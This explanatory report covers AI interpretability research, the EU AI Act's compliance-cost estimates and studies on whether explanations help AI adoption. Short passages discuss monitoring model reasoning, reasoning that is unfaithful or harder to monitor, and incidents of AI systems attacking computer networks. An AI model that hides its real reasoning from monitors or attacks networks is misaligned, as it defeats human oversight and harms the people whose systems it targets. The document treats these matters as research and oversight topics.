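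Two of the largest companies have moved away from trying to explain their models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and tracing the causes of incidents, including AI systems' attacks on real computer networks. These changes are evidence that a complete explanation is not close, but also that a partial one is useful, because companies now rely on it to investigate failures.

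### Reading the neurons directly

Work published in January 2026 suggests that researchers may not need the second network, the autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a language model as compactly as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

The case became much better known in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job. This figure treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about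 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, but the estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, though someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and cautions against treating the percentage as precise.

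In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. A second AI model, given only the description, could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. That test is fairly easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with a particular neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted the values that its description implied. This repaired 73 per cent of the maximum damage that such a substitution could repair.

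Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported similar findings from Anthropic's research fellowship in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

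Interpreting a model through its own neurons could reduce the cost considerably, because it doesn't require training a dictionary of millions of features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, too many for people to describe by hand but not too many for AI agents. However, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

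Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't make a whole model easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An investigator who wants to know why it gave an answer therefore has more to read, even if each part is clear. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

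### Reasoning that people can read

Many AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This reasoning is another kind of evidence about how they work, and a person or another program can read it and stop the agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats such design choices as trade-offs between safety and performance. For example, requiring an agent to reason in a form people can read may slow it down. DeepMind aims to improve the safer designs so that they lose less performance and developers have less reason to avoid them.

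On this account, making a model interpretable carries a penalty at any given time, but research can reduce it. The reported penalties for interpretable language models loosely fit that pattern. OpenAI's sparse models need at least 100 times the compute of ordinary ones, while Guide Labs reported a far smaller penalty less than a year later. But Guide Labs also explains much less of its model, which accounts for some of the difference.

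Readable reasoning has little downside at the moment because writing out the steps also helps models solve harder problems. The downside will grow if developers find that agents work faster by passing numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Requiring readable reasoning would then slow those agents down, and a company that voluntarily kept its agents' reasoning readable could lose customers to one that did not.

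The larger problem is that a model's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested this in the ordinary model Qwen2.5, on a scale from 0, where its predictions depended entirely on the information in its written explanation, to 1, where they did not depend on it at all. The scores were consistently above 0.8. Their method tracks small changes in the model's internal numbers, so it may miss some ways in which written steps shape an answer, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating such text as an explanation.

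Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, companies will have to look inside their models for information they can now read in the written reasoning.

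### What a law could require of a frontier model

A company cannot give a regulator a complete account of how a frontier model reaches its answers, or use the model's internals to prove that it has no dangerous behaviour that tests have missed. A law that required either would effectively ban frontier models. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrongly told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had resolved this black-box problem.

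A law that allowed only inherently interpretable language models would currently limit companies to something like Steerling-8B, and part of even that model still can't be interpreted. Under such a law, a bank that scores loan applications could go back to an additive model and probably lose little accuracy, but a company that sells a programming assistant has no such alternative and would have to offer a much weaker product.

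Language models can be partly explained, so opponents of interpretability requirements would also be wrong to say that nothing can be. A bank that used a language model to assess applications could tell applicants what differences in their application would have changed the decision. Finding these counterfactuals doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the bank would have to check each one with different wording, because the decision can depend on phrasing as well as facts. A law could also require developers of frontier models to investigate serious incidents using internal evidence, monitor the model's internal activity for known dangers, and report how far its written reasoning can be trusted. Anthropic already does some of this work. Meeting these requirements would mainly take staff, compute and time rather than make the model less capable.

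Such duties would be hard to enforce if only the developer could inspect the model's internals. Nearly all the evidence that neurons are readable comes from open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on companies' private designs. The European AI Office's new power to demand access to systems could help settle that question if the office has staff who can analyze a model's weights.

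## Compliance costs and the claim that early design is cheaper

A bank that keeps its black box and explains it afterwards loses no accuracy, so an interpretability requirement mainly adds staff time and expense. The best-known estimate of this compliance cost comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for while drafting the AI Act. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led the work with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study estimates the cost of five duties that the Commission was considering for high-risk systems.

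### Pricing one system

The researchers split each duty into tasks and took a standard time for each task from tables that the German government uses. They multiplied the time by €32 an hour, the average wage in the EU's information and communication sector. Writing instructions for users, for example, takes 25 hours and costs €800. They then added purchases and extra staff, such as a tenth of a data scientist's working year for human oversight. All the figures are for a system worth €170,000.

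| Duty | Time spent on tasks | Extra staff and purchases | Total | Share of the system's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | – | €2,763 | 1.6% |
| Documents and records | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 | 2.6% |
| Informing users | €3,627 | – | €3,627 | 2.1% |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 | 4.6% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 | 6.3% |
| All five | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 | 17.2% |

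Informing users and providing human oversight are the closest of these to an interpretability requirement. Together they cost €11,391, or 39 per cent of the total and 6.7 per cent of the system's value. They match such a requirement only roughly, because the oversight cost also covers detecting malfunctions and stopping the system, which a firm would need to do even if its model were interpretable.

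The estimate leaves out the cost that opponents worry about most. Renda and colleagues list "changes in system design to enable explainability and transparency" under the duty to inform users, but they give no price. They had found little research on the subject and thought only companies could supply a figure. The €11,391 therefore covers the work of describing and supervising a system, but not the work of making it easier to understand.

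Some of the figures the researchers do give are doubtful. They list 1,800 minutes for answering users' questions in a column headed "per month", but count those minutes only once in the total for the year. If the minutes are monthly, informing users would cost about €14,200 instead of €3,627. AI companies and other experts also told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low, but the researchers kept it as an EU average. Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31 per cent of the system's value.

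Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, though it includes tasks that a firm does once, such as learning what the rules require. When they estimate the cost for the whole economy, they apply it only to each year's new spending on AI, so a system bought in 2022 adds nothing in 2023. But a firm would have to keep paying for the extra staff, at €12,800 a year. Over five years that would come to €64,000, more than a third of what the system is worth.

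A cost estimate should also subtract the cost of anything the firm would have done without the AI Act, such as a lender's existing accuracy tests on its models. The researchers assumed that existing practice could save a firm at most half the cost, though nobody had measured how much firms were already doing. They gave the full saving to the IT sector and about 6 per cent to transport, which uses much less data, and assumed the other sectors would catch up over time. By 2025 the average saving was 36 per cent, which reduced the cost per system to €18,629.

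### From €29,277 to €31 billion

Renda and colleagues estimated the total cost for the EU by dividing forecasts of AI spending by €170,000 and multiplying the result by the cost per system. The sum of their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 varies widely with how fast the market grows and how much of it the law covers.

| What the total covers | Slow market growth | Fast market growth |
|---|---|---|
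| All AI, with nothing subtracted for existing practice | €13.6 billion | €31.3 billion |
| The 10% of AI assumed to be high-risk, after subtracting existing practice | €1.0 billion | €2.4 billion |

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published in July 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, gives a figure that matches the largest of these totals. It also predicts that the law would reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the researchers behind the earlier study, points out that Mueller applied the 17 per cent cost to all AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and ignored what firms already do.

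Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen the 10 per cent share arbitrarily and that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35 per cent of the economy. But the draft law covered only particular uses within those sectors, such as education systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Even if 35 per cent of AI were high-risk, the five-year total would be about €11 billion, or €8.5 billion after subtracting the cost of existing practice. The €31 billion figure is therefore far too high for the law the Commission proposed. Mueller was right that the 10 per cent share is uncertain, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that the real share is unknown.

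Mueller also argued that if companies already do most of what the law requires, the law is unnecessary. A Commission official answered that people's rights and safety cannot depend on companies' good will. Careful firms pay little because the law hardly changes what they do. Careless firms, the law's main target, pay much more, so any average understates their compliance costs.

The think tank's other widely quoted figure was a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. It came from an expert at Philips, who had estimated what a medical-device company with 100 employees would pay to set up its first quality management system (the procedures for designing and checking its products), get one product approved and run the system for a year. Renda and colleagues put the cost at between €216,000 and €319,000 for a company of 50 people.

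According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because most companies that make AI already have such a system. A start-up may well not have one, so some firms would face a real expense. But they would pay it even if every model they sold were a short rule list, so it is a poor measure of what interpretability costs.

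Both sides had an interest in the result. The Commission paid for an estimate of the cost of its own proposal. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose current donors, listed in ITIF's *Our Supporters*, include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Its board in 2021 included executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, according to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021). The funding matters less here because both totals start from the same cost per system and the assumptions that separate them are visible.

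Neither total includes the cost of delay. Renda and colleagues call late entry to the market a major cost but do not estimate it. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that a total for compliance leaves out higher prices for customers, the extra burden on small firms and any change in public trust. These estimates are therefore weak evidence about whether the rules delay AI products.

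### What companies said in 2025

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides more recent evidence from 15 interviews and a workshop, held in September and October 2025 with companies preparing for the Act and with civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The interviews are more useful for identifying where compliance work arises than for estimating its cost.

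The online bank N26 said the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with the risk-management rules that German banks already follow. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, thought human oversight was the only really new element. If these firms are typical, regulated firms already do much more than half the work, but they save least on human oversight, one of the duties closest to interpretability. A bank that already did everything except human oversight would still pay €7,764, according to Renda and colleagues' figures.

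Overlap between two sets of rules saves a company money only if the authorities accept one document for both. N26 complained that it had to document the same things twice, in two formats.

Other companies complained about upkeep. An interviewee at the forklift maker Jungheinrich would rather register a system than write 20 to 50 documents about it and keep them current. A small legal technology company said that each round of development now includes another compliance and legal review. A founder in digital health said that a start-up making high-risk products has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with its chief technology officer. Such costs are hardest on small firms because they do not shrink in proportion to sales.

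Hacker and colleagues chose their interviewees to cover a range of views, so the answers cannot show how common each problem is. The companies also knew that the EU was considering relaxing the Act, which gave them a reason to emphasise the burden. Nobody can check their predictions against actual spending until the high-risk rules apply.

### Vague rules and rules that are too exact

The wording of a duty also affects what it costs. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week experiment on this, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Each week for seven weeks, a sociology student drafted a rule requiring developers to explain their AI. A computer science student then tried to comply, using models that predicted, for example, heart disease or loan defaults. She also tried to get round the rule by building an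 obviously bad model or explanation that satisfied its wording. The whole team, including the students' academic advisers, discussed the results.

The word "confidence" caused several rounds of confusion. An early draft required developers to show the confidence of each output, and the next required them to disclose and justify how they scored it. The engineers did not know whether it meant the probability the model gave, a score from the explanation tool or the model's accuracy. They also asked what to do with methods that produce no meaningful score. The policy student then told developers to follow "industry best practices", but the engineers knew of no agreed ones. He eventually dropped the requirement.

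The students could settle such questions at two meetings a week, but a company would have to pay lawyers and engineers to guess the answers. Several companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed did not know which authority to ask. A company that guesses wrong may do unnecessary work or have to redo work it has already done.

Vague rules also left room for evasion. The computer science student deliberately used unbalanced data to train a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She stated plainly in her explanation that the model weighted age heavily for people over 50 and lightly for younger people. The policy team suspected a problem and exposed the bias by asking questions, but a busy regulator with a checklist might have accepted the explanation.

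More exact wording caused a different problem. To prevent long, off-putting explanations, the policy student limited them to three lines of 12-point type. Anyone can check whether an explanation meets that limit, but the engineers could not fit enough information into the space, and most charts were ruled out. When he removed the limit, the explanations became longer and easier to understand. The experiment did not test how a company would behave, but a company that wanted to reveal little could comply fully with three uninformative lines. American refusal notices have a similar weakness, because they need not say why a factor counted.

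The last draft avoided some of these problems by stating who the explanation was for and what it should help them do. It asked for examples of good use and misuse, and for language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. The team also concluded that developers often need to test explanations on real people. A rule that required explanations to pass such a test would be a performance standard, which prescribes only the result. Empty text would fail the test, but the developer would have to recruit participants and perhaps repeat the test when the system changed. The last draft did not require such a test, and Renda and colleagues did not include one in their cost estimate for the duty to inform users.

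The experiment involved only one pair of students, and nobody recorded how much time or money compliance took, so it shows how wording creates work but not how much. It also suggests regulators could remove some of that work cheaply by having engineers try to comply with a draft before it becomes law.

### Does it cost more to fix software later?

Supporters of safety by design say that firms can avoid much of the compliance cost by planning for interpretability from the start. The idea has a long history in software engineering. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the engineer Barry Boehm collected figures from large projects at companies such as IBM and TRW. By these figures, correcting a mistaken requirement after delivery could cost up to 100 times as much as correcting it at the beginning. On small projects the ratio was nearer four or five.

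Suppose a customer wanted prices in euros but the specification says dollars. Fixing this on the first day means changing a word. Two years later, programmers have to change the database, the invoices and the manual, then retest everything. Textbooks turned Boehm's figures into a steeply rising curve, which many people treated as a general law. The evidence behind some versions of the curve was poor. Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who investigated the sources, traced one popular set of figures to notes from an IBM training course.

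Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the claim in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using records from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which engineers logged the time they spent on each defect. If the claim held generally, defects that survived into later stages should have taken much longer to fix. They found no consistent or substantial increase. They suggest that the effect may be a relic of older ways of working, and that it now appears only in some kinds of project.

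This is good evidence against applying a multiple of 100 to every project. It is weaker evidence about badly run projects, because these teams followed a disciplined method with regular reviews, which may have kept late repairs cheap. The records also concern defects in ordinary software. A bank that finds it cannot interpret its credit model has no single faulty line to correct and may have to replace the whole model. So neither Boehm's figures nor the newer ones measure the cost of adding interpretability late.

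### Which tasks can wait

Early work has a disadvantage that the curve leaves out, which is that a firm may do it for products that never reach customers. Suppose planning for interpretability costs E for each project, adding it later costs L, and a share s of projects end up needing it. Planning early is cheaper on average only if

E < s × L

If one project in five turns out to need interpretability, planning for it early in every project saves money only if adding it later costs more than five times as much. The argument for safety by design is therefore strongest for tasks that are cheap at the start and very expensive or impossible later.

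Keeping data records is the clearest example. In the Commission's public consultation, some respondents said that developers of existing systems could not recreate many of their datasets. A legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which made it very hard to show that a high-risk product complied. The company cannot fix this by spending more later, because the training records belong to someone else.

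Renda and colleagues allow 23 minutes of staff time for keeping the datasets, or about €12. That is too low for large datasets because it doesn't include storage. Privacy law can also require a firm to delete personal data, in which case the firm may have to keep a description instead. But even if the cost were many times higher, a developer would be unwise to leave this task until later. The same applies to keeping old versions of a model, because a bank cannot reliably explain last year's refusal if it has overwritten the model that made it.

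Changing the type of model late is possible but often expensive. A bank may need only minutes to train an additive model on a table of loan records, but it must then check the new model, set new cut-offs and retrain its staff. Switching a language model to an interpretable design can mean starting again, since a model like Steerling-8B needs training text labelled with concepts. The coupon study is some of the only direct evidence that planning for a readable model gives a better result, though it measured profit, not development costs.

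Post hoc explanations are much easier to add. The student in Nahar and colleagues' experiment produced them for neural networks and large collections of decision trees not designed to be readable, and she revised them as the rule changed. A firm can also write its notices and instructions late, and writing them early is risky while the rules are unsettled. Tiplu's head of compliance told Hacker and colleagues that the company did not know which work to do now and which to postpone. Within a year, the EU had delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months.

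Early preparation can still go well. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology company, said that the company had built testing and transparency into its system early and that the Act's demands were "by no means unfeasible". This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the cost of the preparation. A lender with a limited budget would do best to keep data records and choose its type of model carefully from the start, but leave the exact wording of its explanations until regulators have settled what they require.

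## Experiments and surveys on whether explanation helps or hinders adoption

Some firms may decide not to use AI at all, which estimates of compliance cost don't account for. Opponents of interpretability requirements expect that a duty to explain would deter firms, because it adds work and legal risk. Supporters think firms already avoid systems they can't understand, so better explanations would make them more willing to adopt AI.

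Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a well-known version of the supporters' prediction in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully limit what an opaque system might do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He adds that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage lending because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

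The mortgage example fits both predictions. If the law makes a lender give up a black-box model, it has deterred adoption, but better interpretability would let that lender use the model. The example also overstates what American law requires, since a lender may be able to comply with a post hoc explanation. Amodei gives no figures on how many firms hold back, and Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations. Even so, Amodei opposes requiring companies to inspect their models' internals at this stage, because the methods are so new that it isn't clear what a law should require. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models.

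### Reminding managers about the law

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether regulation deters adoption. It reminded American managers of various laws and asked about their plans for AI. An earlier version of the study, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the detailed figures.

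In August 2019 the researchers recruited managers online from businesses with at least 50 employees in healthcare, retail, or automotive and transport. They kept 1,245 after removing people who weren't managers, worked for smaller firms or hadn't paid attention. Every manager first read that early users of AI were benefiting from it. A control group of about a fifth of the managers then read that managers need to think about safety, privacy, bias and the "explainability" of algorithms. The others read about one of four kinds of regulation instead. Each manager then said how many business processes would use AI in the following year, from none to ten or more, and the average answer was 3.4.

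| What the managers read about | Change in planned processes, all firms | 95% confidence interval | Change in small firms | Change in large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law on AI | −0.55 | −1.06 to −0.04 | −19% | −11% |
| Rules from their industry's own agency | −0.39 | −0.87 to +0.10 | −16% | −3% |
| Existing laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination | −0.62 | −1.10 to −0.14 | −21% | −10% |
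| California's new privacy law | −0.44 | −0.83 to −0.06 | −21% | −2% |

All four reminders lowered the average, by between 11 and 18 per cent, though the reduction for agency rules could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules deter firms less than a general law does. The figures are too imprecise to show this, because the two effects differ by less than 0.2 of a process and each is uncertain by about half a process in either direction.

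The reductions were larger in small firms, defined as those with annual revenue below $10 million. In larger firms, none of the four reductions was statistically significant. This fits the complaint from European start-ups that compliance costs don't shrink in proportion to sales.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary of the published paper, reports that the reminders lowered planned adoption in healthcare and retail but not in the automotive sector. It suggests this was because automotive managers were optimistic about AI. But the sample included only about 230 of them, with fewer than 50 reading each text, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agency reminder also differed in this sector, telling managers that the American road safety regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving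 vehicles.

None of the texts isolated a duty to explain. The text on the general law came closest by describing a requirement for firms to disclose how they designed and trained their systems, but it also covered safety, bias and privacy. Two of the agency texts mentioned transparency. Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration would assess how firms handled "transparency and explainability", and they planned about 3 per cent fewer processes than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Retail managers read that firms would probably have to assess and disclose their systems' effects on issues including transparency, and they planned 21 per cent fewer. But retail managers planned 21 to 25 per cent fewer processes whichever text they read, so transparency probably wasn't the reason.

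The control group had also read about explainability. If the thought of having to explain an algorithm puts managers off, it had already lowered the researchers' baseline. A better test would describe the same law to two groups but include a duty to explain in only one description.

The largest reduction came from reminding managers of laws that already applied to them. These managers had no new duties to meet, so the likely deterrent was fear of a lawsuit. Lee and colleagues attribute the reduction to uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI, and suggest that clearer rules could lead more firms to adopt AI. They didn't test this, but it is plausible given how much trouble vague wording caused in the experiment with the two students.

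The study also measured intentions rather than behaviour, a limitation noted in the Brookings summary. Managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, and their answers had no consequences for them. About 77 per cent said their workplace already used machine learning, although the text they had just read said that only 47 per cent of companies used any AI, so many of them may have defined the term too broadly. A manager facing a real law would have time to seek advice and would know that competitors had to obey it too.

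The managers' other answers don't suggest that they were cutting back on AI overall, as their total AI budgets did not fall significantly. After reading about the general law, managers moved about three percentage points of the budget into planning their AI strategy and allocated less to training staff and buying software. Healthcare managers planned to file more patents, while retail managers planned to file fewer.

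*Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a survey experiment with managers of Danish firms, found that those with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose AI regulation, but also more likely to express concern about the technology. Perhaps they had found compliance burdensome or had more to lose from new rules.

### What people do with an explanation

The supporters' prediction assumes that people want explanations. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this by asking participants to act as loan officers for an American lender. They had a real interest-free loan of $10,000 to allocate between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the ratings and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of how the system produced them.

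*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when they could. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on the outcome. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

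Participants had a financial reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. But those with the most to gain from ignoring discrimination were the least likely to look at the explanations.

A second experiment found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't at stake. The system rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a rating based on the gap would probably be wrong. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per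 cent, only when Chan took them through this reasoning.

Most participants wanted the prediction and fewer than half wanted the reasons, which counts against the idea that a lack of explanations keeps people from using AI. It also weakens the argument that firms will provide explanations without a law because their own staff will demand them. Customers may feel differently, and Mohammadi and colleagues assume in their model of competing firms that customers value explanations. Professional loan officers, who have to defend their decisions to a manager, may also behave differently from participants in an experiment. The duty to give borrowers reasons for a refusal partly avoids the problem, because the lender has to send them whether or not its staff want to see them.

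Explanations might still help the people who read them. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were 73 per cent accurate. A normal AI model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with a heatmap of the X-ray raised it by 4.4 points.

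The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heatmaps often highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't take this as a warning. A heatmap covers only one patient, unlike the readable rule about asthma patients, so the experiment provides evidence about a common kind of post hoc explanation, not about inherently interpretable models. It also used written cases and doesn't show whether a hospital would be more willing to buy a system with heatmaps.

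Written explanations can be more persuasive than heatmaps, which is a problem when the advice is wrong. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Washington, in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed proposals for innovations. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the evaluators' decisions agreed more with those of four experts when an AI simply recommended passing or rejecting each proposal. Adding an explanation written by a language model removed the improvement.

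The explanations mattered most when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who read one were more willing to reject a proposal, so they passed fewer proposals that the experts disliked but rejected considerably more that the experts wanted to keep. The explanations increased the use of AI in the narrow sense that people followed more of its advice. But a language model can write a fluent argument for either verdict, regardless of what produced the verdict. A law that only required firms to attach explanatory text could therefore make their decisions worse.

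### What European firms say is stopping them

Experiments can show how people respond to a text or a screen, but not what stops firms from using AI in practice. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied these barriers with data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which surveys about 157,000 businesses. They compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Over that time, the average share of firms using at least three types of AI rose from about 3 to about 15 per cent.

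The researchers sorted Eurostat's eight possible reasons for not using AI into three groups. The first is cost alone. The second combines legal uncertainty, ethical concerns and worries about data protection. The third, which they call "mismatch", covers a lack of expertise or suitable data, incompatible equipment and the view that AI isn't useful to the business. They then estimated how adoption varied with these obstacles, controlling for country, industry and other influences such as staff training and labour law.

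The table shows how the share of firms using at least three types of AI varied with how common each obstacle was. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of spread. For example, −0.16 means that where legal, ethical and privacy concerns were one standard deviation more common, that share was 0.16 standard deviations lower.

| Obstacle | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.11 | 0.02 (not significant) |
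| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.16 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Mismatch of data, skills and equipment | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.27 |

Up to 2024, industries where firms worried more about cost or the law used less AI. By 2025 this pattern had disappeared, and low adoption was associated with mismatch instead. Cette and colleagues suggest that legal and ethical worries held firms back while AI was new, and that firms later struggled more to find the skills and data to use it well. They think AI companies' low introductory prices may explain why cost stopped mattering.

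The share of firms reporting legal uncertainty and privacy concerns grew substantially, and by 2025 these were the most common obstacles after a lack of expertise. A concern can become more common and still stop predicting which firms adopt AI, if firms that use a lot of AI are about as likely to have it as firms that use little.

The figures may also reflect reverse causation, where adoption affects the obstacles that firms report. For example, many insurers might try AI and discover data protection problems when they consult their lawyers, while few construction firms try it and so few discover any. Insurance would then have both more AI and more legal worries. A researcher comparing the two industries might conclude that legal worries don't hinder adoption, even if they had stopped some insurers from going further with AI.

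The survey's wording can also bias the results in the opposite direction. Eurostat's item on cost counts firms that "do not use AI technologies because the costs seem too high". A firm that starts using AI drops out of that count, so cost appears to become less of an obstacle as adoption rises, even if prices stay the same.

Cette and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by replacing each industry's reported obstacles with the average for the same industry in other countries. A German insurer's use of AI should not affect what Spanish insurers report, so a link that remains after this change is less likely to run from adoption to obstacles. Their overall finding about obstacles held. But the method works less well if insurers everywhere adopt AI at the same time and discover the same problems. The comparison between periods is also less certain than the overall finding, because each column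 of the table uses only 350 country-industry combinations. The individual obstacles overlap so much that they could not separate the effect of legal uncertainty from that of ethical or privacy concerns.

The study has two more serious gaps as evidence about interpretability requirements. Eurostat's list doesn't include opacity or a duty to explain, so a firm that rejected a black box for either reason would have to tick something else, such as legal uncertainty. The GDPR and the AI Act also apply in all 15 countries. The researchers compared countries and industries with one another and removed changes common to them all, so they had no group outside these laws for measuring the laws' effect on adoption. The study is still good evidence that missing skills and data are now a major obstacle. An interpretability requirement could make a shortage of skills worse, since a firm without AI specialists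 would also struggle to explain its systems.

### How well banks understand the AI they use

Banks and insurers have stronger reasons than most firms to worry about explainability. WatersTechnology's *Firms worry that lack of 'explainability' will be regulatory roadblock for AI* reports that people in charge of AI at financial firms feared opacity could significantly delay the use of generative AI for certain tasks, as regulators asked for more clarity. Like Amodei's mortgage example, this combines the two predictions, because the feared delay would come from regulators' response to opacity.

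Surveys suggest that financial firms see a lack of explainability as a risk but usually adopt AI anyway. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), which covers the industry worldwide. The summary lists a lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks, along with privacy, bias and unreliable output, but it lists poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled people as the barriers to adoption. Cette and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the EU.

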